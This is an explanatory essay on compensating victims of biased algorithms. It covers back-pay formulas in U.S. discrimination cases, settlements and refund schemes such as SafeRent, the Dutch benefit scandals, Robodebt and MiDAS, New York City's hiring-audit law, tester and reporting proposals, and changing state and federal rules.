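Once a court or government accepts that a biased system harmed a group, it still has to decide whom to pay and how much. Suppose a biased hiring screen rejects 600 applicants, including 100 who would have got a job without the bias, and each of those 100 loses $30,000 in pay. The group has lost $3 million, but nobody can identify the 100 people who lost it. The table compares four ways to respond.

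| Approach | Company pays | Each of the 100 who lost a job gets | The other 500 get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each applicant must prove her own loss | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The company must disprove each claim, and manages it for 200 people who lost nothing | $12 million | $30,000 | $30,000 each for 300 people |
| The group shares the total loss equally | $3 million | $5,000 | $5,000 each |
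| The money pays for changes or services | $3 million | No direct payment | No direct payment |

### Making the employer disprove each claim

In the 1970s the U.S. government sued a trucking company that had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The government had specific evidence about only about 40 employees, and the company argued that nobody else should receive anything without similar proof. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) and divided such cases into two stages. In the first, the government must prove that discrimination was the employer's regular practice, which is enough for an order to stop it. In the second, every member of the group who applied and was turned down counts as a victim unless the employer shows a lawful reason for that person's rejection.

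The court justifies this presumption in a footnote. Proof of a general practice makes it more likely that any single rejection was part of it. The employer is also a proven wrongdoer by then, and it holds the records and knows best why it rejected each person.

The point about likelihood is weaker for a biased screen. The trucking company had a policy of discrimination, so bias probably explained most of its rejections of minority drivers, whereas in the example above bias may explain only one rejection in six. But the point about records is stronger, because the applicant cannot examine the model at all. If the presumption applied, the employer would have to rerun the old applications through a corrected screen and show who would have failed anyway. The presumption would therefore give the employer a reason to keep its old models that it otherwise lacks.

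People who never applied get less help. The court allowed them to claim, but they first had the "difficult task" of proving that they should be treated as applicants. The trucking company's employees could at least say that they had known about the driving jobs and thought it pointless to apply, which a woman who never saw a job advert could not say.

### Dividing a calculated total

The presumption can make an employer pay for more jobs than the group lost. A federal appeals court faced a related problem in 1974, in a case brought by Black workers at a pipe factory in Birmingham, Alabama. Tests, diploma requirements and seniority rules had kept most of them in the lowest-paid jobs. There were more workers than promotions, and the better jobs had come up over many years at different rates of pay, so no one could reconstruct who would have got which job. The court ruled that the workers could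 still receive back pay. It suggested comparing their earnings with those of similar white employees and dividing the difference among the Black workers, and said any uncertainty should count against the employer that had caused it.

Applied to the screen, this method, called formula relief, gives each of the 600 rejected applicants $5,000. The 500 who lost nothing receive $2.5 million in total, and the 100 who lost $30,000 each are underpaid by the same amount. One judge in the pipe factory case objected to this, arguing that a court may not take one party's property and give it to someone who has not shown a loss. The usual answer is that each applicant had a one-in-six chance of having lost $30,000, and that chance is worth $5,000.

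The largest test of the method in recent years involved the hiring of firefighters in New York City. Between 1999 and 2007 the city used two written exams that Black and Hispanic candidates failed more often than white ones, and it could not show that the exams measured what the job required. In *United States of America v. City of New York*, Garaufis (2012), the federal judge in the case, explains how an expert calculated the number of jobs lost. On one exam, Black candidates passed at 67% of the white rate, which eliminated about 519 of them. If those 519 had passed the physical test and other checks as often as the candidates who passed the written exam, the city would have hired about 114 of them. Similar calculations for Hispanic candidates and for the other exam brought the total to 293 lost jobs. The city objected that this assumed every group could do equally well on a fair exam.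 Garaufis called such objections unsupported in law.

The judge put the lost wages at $128.7 million, including those of people the city had hired late, and then had to divide them. In a second ruling, *Memorandum & Order* (2012), he approved a method that bases each person's share on the probability of being hired. The number of lost jobs is divided by the number of eligible claimants, and each claimant receives that fraction of one firefighter's lost pay, minus the same fraction of what the claimant earned elsewhere. With 100 lost jobs and 600 claimants, the fraction is one-sixth. If the firefighter's pay was $30,000, a woman who earned $18,000 in another job would have lost $12,000 had she been certain to get the job, so she would receive $2,000.

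The two sides also disagreed about people who did not file a claim. Suppose only 300 of the 600 rejected applicants come forward. New York wanted to divide the total by everyone who might have been eligible, so each claimant would still get $5,000 and the company would keep the other $1.5 million. Garaufis chose to divide it by the number of eligible people who claimed, which gives them $10,000 each. He accepted that they might receive a windfall, but said it came from people who had not claimed and not from the city. His choice matters even more for algorithmic bias, because many victims do not know they are victims. Under the city's method, a company with a well-hidden system would pay less because fewer victims would claim.

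The case settled before an appeals court had reviewed this method. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Amended Monetary Relief Consent Decree* (2014) gave 1,470 people about $99 million, including interest and health benefits, an average of $67,000 each. There were about five claimants for each lost job, although some had been hired late and claimed only for the delay. Claimants had to have taken one of the exams, met the minimum requirements for a firefighter at the time and stated their race on a claim form, but they did not have to prove that a fair exam would have got them the job.

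### The objection to "Trial by Formula"

Walmart's female employees had hoped to have their compensation calculated from a sample. An appeals court had approved a plan to examine some of their claims, work out what share were valid and how much those were worth, and apply the result to the rest. If a court did this with the 600 rejected applicants, it might examine 60 and find ten valid claims worth $30,000 each. It would then assume 100 valid claims in all and award $3 million.

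The total is the same as under formula relief, but the Supreme Court rejected the plan in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). Title VII bars a court from awarding back pay to anyone the employer turned down "for any reason other than discrimination". Walmart was therefore entitled to defend itself against each woman's claim, as the trucking company had been. The court held that the rules on class actions, which are only procedural, cannot take that defence away.

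The New York formula came a year later and survived because it included this step. The city could challenge each person's eligibility and produce evidence of their other earnings. After that, there were still more qualified people than jobs, so the judge shared the money among them. Choosing between them would have meant what an earlier ruling he quoted called a "quagmire of hypothetical judgments". *Dukes* therefore seems to allow a formula at the end of a case, but not in place of hearing the employer's defences. Even a brief hearing for each person would be impractical when a screen has rejected a million applicants.

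In 2016 the Supreme Court was more willing to accept averages. Workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so an expert filmed a sample of workers and calculated averages, which the jury applied to everyone. The class won $2.9 million, Justice Kennedy recounts in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, and the court upheld the verdict by six votes to two. The court's test, quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, was whether each class member "could have relied on that sample to establish liability" in a case of their own.

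A Tyson worker could have done so, because wage law has long let employees rely on reasonable estimates when the employer failed to keep records. Every worker at the plant had put on protective gear, so the main question was how long that took. Most rejected job applicants could not do the same, because 500 of the 600 applicants lost nothing and an average rejection rate would not win any of them an individual case. *Tyson Foods* may help more where a vendor has deleted the model that would have shown who was harmed, since the missing evidence would again be the defendant's fault. Courts would still have to extend a rule about wages to discrimination.

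In *Litigation Matters*, the class-action lawyer Trask calls the decision "easily limited to its facts". Even in that case, the money was hard to share. The jury had awarded less than half of what the workers asked for, so it must have doubted some of the expert's estimates, but nobody could tell which. Chief Justice Roberts warned in a separate opinion that the award could not stand if there was no way to keep the money from going to workers who were owed nothing.

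### What back pay leaves out

The $30,000 in these examples is lost pay because a disparate-impact claim under Title VII brings no damages for distress and no punitive damages. If the shop chain's screen rejected a woman and she found an equally well-paid job the next week, she would receive almost nothing, however unfair the screen was. Even for intentional discrimination, Title VII caps combined distress and punitive damages at $300,000 per person for the largest employers and $50,000 for the smallest.

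Back pay also cannot cover wages lost more than two years before someone first complains to the EEOC. If a screen had been biased for six years before anyone noticed and complained, claimants could not recover the wages lost in the first four. This rule costs claimants more when bias is hidden than when everyone can see it from the start, as at Duke Power.

The limits on compensation vary between fields. The Fair Housing Act lets people who win a disparate-impact case recover damages for all the harm they suffered, including distress. A tenant rejected because of a biased score may therefore have a more valuable claim than a job applicant rejected because of the same kind of software.

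### Paying for changes or services

When each person's share would be tiny, or nobody has a list of the people affected, a court may approve a settlement that spends the money on their behalf. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had passed on users' search terms to other websites. After legal costs, an equal division would have given each of the roughly 129 million class members about four cents, so the parties agreed to give the money to universities and organisations that work on privacy. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the users had standing to sue. In dissent, Justice Thomas objected that the class members had received nothing of value for giving up their claims.

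In the hiring example, $3 million could pay for independent tests of the screen or for guaranteed interviews for people it had rejected. Tests would help future applicants, most of whom are not among the 100 people who lost jobs. Guaranteed interviews direct more of the benefit to those 100, since an applicant who would have failed a fair screen gains only another chance to compete. But an interview is of little use to someone who has since settled into another career. Both uses make most sense for money that nobody claims, or alongside payments to individuals.

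### What governments and companies have actually paid

Few cases of algorithmic bias have led to large payments. The table compares the three best-known examples with two cases of mass error by government software, in Australia and Michigan, that were not about bias against a protected group.

| Case | Amount | People | What a person had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent tenant scores, Massachusetts | $2.275 million, including legal costs | More than 400 tenants, according to press reports | A housing voucher, a SafeRent score and a refused application |
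| Dutch childcare benefits | At least €30,000 each | About 40,000 parents by 2025 | That the tax authority had treated them unjustly |
| Dutch student grants | €61 million set aside | More than 10,000 students | A penalty that followed a check by the student finance agency |
| Robodebt, Australia | A$751 million to refund, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | About 381,000 people had paid | A debt calculated by averaging income |
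| MiDAS, Michigan | About $21 million in refunds, plus a $20 million settlement | About 40,000 wrongly accused | A false finding of fraud |

### SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a poor tenant's rent. The landlord's agent refused her because of her score, and would not reconsider when she sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for years. She and others sued, alleging that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers. The lawsuit is one of the 15 enforcement actions that Chien and colleagues collected.

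A federal judge approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but paid $1.175 million for the tenants and $1.1 million for their lawyers. If 400 tenants split the $1.175 million equally, each would get about $2,900, perhaps a month or two of rent in Boston. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score.

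This payment was possible because the lawyers could find voucher holders in the records and point to a specific fault in the score that affected all of them. The settlement also avoided the question of which tenants a better score would have helped. Some landlords might have refused the same people for other reasons, so a trial could have involved examining every application.

### Dutch childcare benefits

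For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Parents could be told to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. Software helped to choose whom to check, and for several years it counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

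A month earlier, the government had promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. Parents had to show that the authority had treated them unjustly, for example by demanding back the whole benefit over a minor error. They did not have to prove that their nationality had influenced the software, which hardly any could have done. The payment therefore also covered Dutch parents whom the authority had treated just as harshly, and the government did not have to determine who had suffered discrimination.

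A flat sum was meant to be quick, and for parents who had already come forward it mostly was. But it also attracted people who had not been wronged, and officials spent much of their time on claims they rejected. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, of whom the authority had recognised about 40,000 by 2025. Parents who had lost far more than €30,000, including some who had lost their homes, had to wait for a full assessment of their file and then apply separately for their remaining losses. Many went to court to get a decision, and the government's timetable for the assessments ran to 2027. Local councils were also supposed to help families with housing, debt, health and work, the clearest example in any of these cases of a remedy that included services as well as money.

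The scheme suggests that a generous flat payment works best when officials can check eligibility from a list. This payment was designed to avoid individual investigations, but officials still had to read each family's file to see whether the authority had been unjust.

### Dutch student grants

The Dutch government used a simpler test for compensation in its next scandal, which involved student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 the student finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to help decide whose address to check. The algorithm rated students as riskier if they were young, attended a vocational college or lived close to their parents. Ethnicity was not one of the criteria, but together they selected students with a migration background more often than other students. Journalists reported in 2023 that almost all the students whose lawyers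 they had contacted had a migration background. An investigation commissioned by the agency found indirect discrimination, and the education minister apologised in March 2024.

In November 2024, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, an average of about €6,000. It would return the grants it had reclaimed and the fines it had collected after these checks, on the ground that inspectors had obtained the evidence unlawfully. Students did not have to prove discrimination or innocence, so even a student with no migration background who had in fact been living with his parents would get his money back.

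Refunding penalised students regardless of background deliberately overpays some of them, but it is easier to administer. DUO knew whom it had penalised and how much each had paid. It had not recorded students' ethnicity, so a scheme restricted to students with a migration background would have required each of them to prove that background. A refund does not, however, compensate students whom inspectors visited and cleared.

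A hiring vendor could copy only half of this. It may have a list of everyone its screen rejected, but it took no money from them that it could return, and a lost chance at a job has no set monetary value.

### When the records name every victim

In Australia's Robodebt program, the victims and the amounts taken from them could be identified. From 2015, the government program checked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The program then demanded that they repay benefits they had been entitled to.

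Income averaging was wrong for anyone with an irregular income, whatever their race, sex or age. The government did not need to estimate how many debts a fair system would have raised, because averaging alone could not lawfully prove any of them. According to its records, it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It began refunds in 2020, and a court approved another A$112 million in 2021, largely in place of interest. The distress was harder to value, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million only in September 2025, after a public inquiry.

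Michigan's system, MiDAS, started checking unemployment claims for fraud in 2013 and replaced some 400 employees. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 85% of MiDAS's fraud findings were false. The state seized tax refunds and wages, and recovered $56.9 million in 2015. As in Australia, officials could review each case and see whom they had wrongly accused, and by 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million.

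Even so, claimants waited years for anything beyond a refund. Malik and colleagues report that a confusing procedure discouraged appeals and that the number of accusations overwhelmed the staff who heard them. People who sued in 2015 first had to show that they could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. Michigan's highest court agreed in July 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million three months later.

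## Audits, reporting duties and regulators that act without a complaint

The tenants, parents and students who received money got it only after somebody noticed a fault and pursued it, often for years. Lawmakers could instead require companies to look for bias themselves and publish the results, or let a public authority examine systems that nobody has complained about. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

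### New York City's Local Law 144

The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

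The auditor must calculate an impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 for women and keep using the tool, but rejected women would then have figures that claimants usually lack.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The shop chain rejects everyone who scores below 70, so the law would cover its screen. If the chain instead sent all 2,000 applications to recruiters and told them to give the score the same weight as experience and references,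 it could decide that the law did not apply, even if the recruiters still followed the score almost every time.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in the law's first months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other employers, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. An employer with no audit that they could find might not use a covered tool, might not have heard of the law, might have seen its results and decided that publishing them was too risky, or might have put the audit on a page that was hard to find.

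Each employer decides whether the law covers its software, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a result the study calls "null compliance". Two employers using the same model could even have different duties because they give its scores different weight.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits, especially if the results are bad. A violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, although the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per vacancy or per applicant. A discrimination lawsuit prompted by a bad audit could cost far more, and no federal rule protects employers that publish one.

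The published results are consistent with this. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recounts that *Null Compliance* found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct audit reports, 96% of them above 0.80. Most of the tools may have been fair, vendors may have adjusted them to satisfy the four-fifths rule, or employers may have kept low ratios private. Readers cannot tell from the published audits which of these explanations is right.

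### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no public register, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies as they went.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since a report in that study had about 30 ratios on average and a single low one is enough to include an audit in the 53%. Some low ratios may also be due to chance, especially in small groups.

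Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some of the people it had assessed, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including these people could change the results. If *s* of *n* women passed and another *x* applicants did not state their sex, the pass rate for women could be as low as *s*/(*n* + *x*), if all the unknown applicants were women who failed, or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if they were all women who passed.

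Suppose 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women pass, and 100 more applicants do not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.90. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, so the true ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, because it assumes that the applicants with missing data all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

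For tools that give scores, the law also requires auditors to use the wrong threshold. They count how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only people who score 90 or more, and 100 men and 60 women do, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.60, which the audit would not have to report.

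An employer can also rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Pooling hid the disparities at pymetrics. Where real data are too scarce, auditors may use "test data". About 16% of the reports did so, and in some the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

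### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city agency relied on complaints to find employers that broke the law. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints. This is unsurprising, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to think the law applies. Applicants also cannot sue under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency had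 not consulted the city's own technology office or followed its formal procedure for reviewing audits.

That comparison is more damaging than the lack of complaints. Both sets of officials had the same documents, so publishing more audits would have helped only if someone at the agency could judge them.

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained staff, money and a research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. The law's weakest point is still that employers decide whether it covers them.

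### Applying under invented names

An outsider can sometimes test a system without the employer's cooperation. Kim and Eisler want to send invented applicants through hiring, lending and housing algorithms, much as civil rights groups have long used human testers. They think existing law needs better information more than it needs new rules.

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Virginia property company told a Black tester that it had no flats available and told a white tester that it did. Neither wanted to rent one. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester, who had been told the truth, could not sue on that ground. Title VII has no identical right to information about jobs, and courts have disagreed about whether testers who apply for jobs they don't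 want can sue. Test results could still support a real applicant's claim or persuade a regulator to investigate.

Online testing usually breaks a website's terms of service, which forbid false profiles. Researchers who planned to create fictitious job seekers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial judge held that breaking terms of service does not by itself violate that law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly, asking whether a person had entered a part of a computer system that was off limits to them. Neither ruling stops a company from deleting the profiles or suing for breach of contract.

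Testers usually send pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex. This can show that software reacts to the name, but it would miss the bias in the shop chain's screen, which ignores sex and penalises long commutes and gaps in employment. To detect that bias, a tester would have to invent one set of applicants with work histories typical of the women who apply and another with histories typical of the men. With about 170 applicants in each set, the tester would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true pass rates were 35% and 50%.

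The chain could object that its real applicants differ from the fictitious ones, and a tester without its records would struggle to answer. Some products are also hard to test in bulk. Pymetrics had applicants play games, so a real person would have had to play the games for every fictitious applicant.

### Reporting results by group

The employer already has better data than a tester could invent. Kim and Eisler would require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their decisions by protected group, so that the figures exist even if nobody suspects discrimination. They model this on the EEO-1 report, in which larger American employers tell the EEOC how many people of each sex and race they employ in each job category.

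To expose a biased screen, the shop chain would have to report not only on its staff but also on how many men and women applied and how many passed, ideally for each job and each version of the screen. If it reported only that 41% of its new employees were women, a reader could not tell whether few women had applied or the screen had rejected many of them.

Mortgage lenders in the United States have reported similar figures for decades. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most of them to record each applicant's race, sex and income and the decision on the application, and the government publishes much of the data. Anyone can compare a lender's refusal rates for Black and white applicants. But the public data leave out credit scores, so a lender can reply that credit history explains any gap. Regulators can use such figures to decide which lenders to investigate, but the figures are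 rarely enough to establish whether a lender broke the law.

### What a regulator would need to see

To act without a complaint, a regulator needs access to more of the company's information. Kim and Eisler propose a right to demand aggregate results for each protected group, but not source code or trade secrets. This would remove one of the companies' main objections to disclosure and give the regulator the statistics for the first step of a disparate-impact case. But the regulator would have to trust the company's figures, and it could not tell from aggregate results whether a score predicts good work or whether a fairer model exists. An investigator who can run the model on the company's premises could check both questions without taking a copy.

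*Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes how the online lender Upstart let an outside monitor examine its model after a campaign group accused the company of racial discrimination. The monitor found that the model did not use proxies for race but approved Black applicants at lower rates, and it identified less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart adopted the monitor's advice about testing but refused to change the model because the alternatives predicted repayment slightly less accurately. The monitor thought the difference too small to matter. Despite its good access, it had no power to make Upstart act on its findings.

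A public authority can impose terms on a company. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. The state also accused Earnest of failing to test its models for disparate impact, and the company agreed to test them in future. The Leadership Conference argues that the threat of liability gives companies a reason to test a model before they use it.

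### The rules in December 2026

Several governments now regulate automated decisions more broadly than New York City does.

| Rule | Main duties | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendors check data for bias, manage risks and document the system; deployers monitor it and keep logs | National authorities | Duties for uses such as hiring and credit start on 2 December 2027 |
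| Colorado's replacement law | Deployers tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | State attorney general | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois employment law | Employers may not use AI with a discriminatory effect and must give notice that they use it | State human rights agency and courts | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California employment rules | Employers may not use automated systems that discriminate and must keep related records for four years | State civil rights agency and courts | In force since 1 October 2025 |

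None of these rules requires companies to report their results regularly by protected group. The EU's comes closest to giving regulators full audit rights. National authorities will be able to demand a vendor's documents and training data, and equality bodies can seek tests of a system if the documents are not enough to establish whether it breaches people's rights. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Public bodies and lenders that score people's creditworthiness must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system, but most private employers need not. Vendors of hiring software will usually certify their own compliance, so the effect of the rules will depend largely on how often the authorities check.

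Colorado has moved away from prevention. Its 2024 law would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems every year. The legislature postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version drops both duties and relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review. A person who receives an explanation still cannot see how the system treats her group.

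Illinois law, as quoted by Kim and Eisler, prohibits AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and it also forbids employers to use postcodes as proxies for protected traits. Employers therefore have good reason to test their software, but no duty to publish the results. California's employment rules let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, and they require employers to keep records, which should preserve some of the evidence claimants need. The state's separate privacy rules require risk assessments for certain uses of personal data, but Kim and Eisler point out that companies file only summaries, with an executive's confirmation, and not results for each group.

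### The federal retreat

The federal government has been moving in the opposite direction. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Although a president cannot repeal Title VII, he can decide how federal agencies use their staff.

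Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* describes an internal memo saying that the EEOC planned to close almost all complaints based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. Complainants would receive letters allowing them to sue. The letters preserve the legal claim, but an applicant loses an investigator who could have obtained the employer's records before she had to pay for a lawsuit. Title VII also lets an EEOC commissioner open a case without a complaint. The agency is now unlikely to use that power against unintentional bias, although it would be most useful against hidden screening systems.

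The Justice Department's opinion of 9 June 2026 reinterprets the statute itself. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) would presume that aptitude tests and similar selection procedures are related to the job. Only "irrational or arbitrary practices" with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. Three weeks later, the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026).

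Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, so private and state-law claims survive. Kim and Eisler add that a later administration can reverse the opinion. But employers will quote it in court, and the Supreme Court may eventually adopt some of its reasoning. States also face federal opposition. In December 2025 another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's original law by name.

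The retreat also affects voluntary testing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking for unintentional bias. An employer may prefer not to test, since finding a disparity and correcting it both now carry legal risks.

### Cost and box-ticking

An audit costs money even when a tool is fair, and the burden is heaviest for small employers. A vendor could spread the cost by paying for one thorough audit of each model it sells. New York City instead puts the duty on employers, who often have no access to the model or its training data. Even if vendors paid for the audits, employers would have to supply some information, because the same model can have different effects with different applicants and thresholds.

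Vague rules are likely to produce lax audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that wants only to comply can choose the auditor that asks for the least. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

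Bad audits can do harm if applicants and regulators take them as proof of fairness. This is a good argument against Local Law 144 in its present form, but a weaker one against audits in general. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format and a rule that employers keep old audits available. A regulator could also choose the auditors, or repeat a random sample of their work as the comptroller did.

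### The privacy cost of counting

Calculating pass rates by race requires knowing or estimating people's race. Many applicants prefer not to say, and some fear that a recruiter will see the answer. The data could also leak or be used for another purpose later. American law generally forbids lenders to ask personal loan applicants about their race, though it treats mortgages differently. The ban protects applicants from some discrimination but makes other discrimination harder to detect.

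Published totals can still reveal a person's result. If only one Native Hawaiian woman applied for a job and the employer reported that no Native Hawaiian women had passed, anyone who knew she had applied would learn her result. New York City lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This protects individuals, but it often removes Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants from the audit. A regulator could combine several years of confidential records to study such groups without publishing small numbers. People would have to trust the regulator with the data, and some have good historical reasons not to.

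### Do disparity rules lead to quotas?

Critics of disparate-impact liability object that it encourages employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal pass rates to make the rates equal, whether or not the original test was fair. The Washington Examiner's *Justice Department sets stage for end of racial hiring quotas* argues that employers have had to find objective tests while also making sure that the people who pass match the general population.

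The critics overstate what the law requires. The usual comparison is between groups of applicants, and an employer can keep a test with unequal results if the test is job-related and no suitable alternative exists. Title VII also does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. But the critics are right that employers respond to more than the legal standard. If a study to defend a test costs $200,000 and equalising the numbers costs almost nothing, a cautious employer may equalise them. New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the candidates who had done well lost their chance of promotion.

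The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the liability has also led employers to judge their own selection criteria by more rigorous standards. A better criterion can narrow a gap between groups without a quota, as it did in the corrected health-care software.

How an employer responds depends partly on what it has to report. New York City asks for ratios but not for evidence that a tool predicts good work. A company that wants a respectable audit can concentrate on the ratio, and the public cannot tell whether it found a better test or adjusted the numbers. If employers also had to publish evidence that their scores predict performance, and list the alternatives they had tried, a company with a sound test could defend an unequal result. Kim and Eisler think measurable results reduce the quota problem when a regulator is looking for bias, but they accept that it returns when a company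 has to correct what the regulator finds.

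## How pollution, climate damage and data breaches compare

Courts and legislatures dealt with diffuse harm long before employers bought screening software. Harm is diffuse when it affects many people, often only slightly, and it is hard to link one act to one victim. Chemicals in drinking water, greenhouse gases, stolen personal data and small overcharges can all cause it. The table compares these four with the bias in the shop chain's screening.

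| | Biased hiring screen | Toxic exposure | Climate damage | Data breach | Small overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims notice it? | They see the rejection but not the bias | Often only when they fall ill, years later | They see the flood but not what emissions added to it | Yes, because the company usually has to tell them | Rarely, unless they check the bill |
| Can anyone identify the source? | Usually one vendor and one deployer | Sometimes, but many firms may have sold the same chemical | Countless emitters, though researchers can estimate the largest shares | The company that lost the data, but often not the thief | Yes, the seller |
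| Can anyone identify the victims? | Everyone rejected, but not who would have passed | At best everyone exposed, but not whose illness it caused | People with damaged property, but not how much of the damage | Everyone whose data leaked, but not who will suffer fraud | Usually, from sales records |
| How large is each loss? | From nothing to a job | From nothing to a fatal illness | From slight damage to a home or a life | Usually little, occasionally a lot | Usually cents or a few dollars |
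| Can anyone test the cause again? | Yes, if the model and applications survive | Only by comparing groups of people | Only in simulations | No | Yes, by recalculating the bill |

A biased screen differs from pollution mainly in that it usually has one known source, which an investigator with the records can run again. Nobody can rerun a cancer patient's life without the chemical, or the last century without one power company. But pollution is easier to measure from outside, because anyone can sample river water, while only the vendor and the chain have the screen's scores. If outsiders cannot get access to the model, or the vendor has deleted it, they cannot rerun the screen either.

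### Toxic exposure

Brennan (1993), in *Environmental Torts*, describes problems much like those of rejected applicants. People may not know they were exposed to a toxic substance, because it disperses in air or water and leaves no clear trace. The disease may appear only years later, after the deadline for suing. Brennan cites an estimate that environmental carcinogens kill at least 10,000 Americans a year, but thinks lawsuits give polluters only a weak incentive to prevent these deaths.

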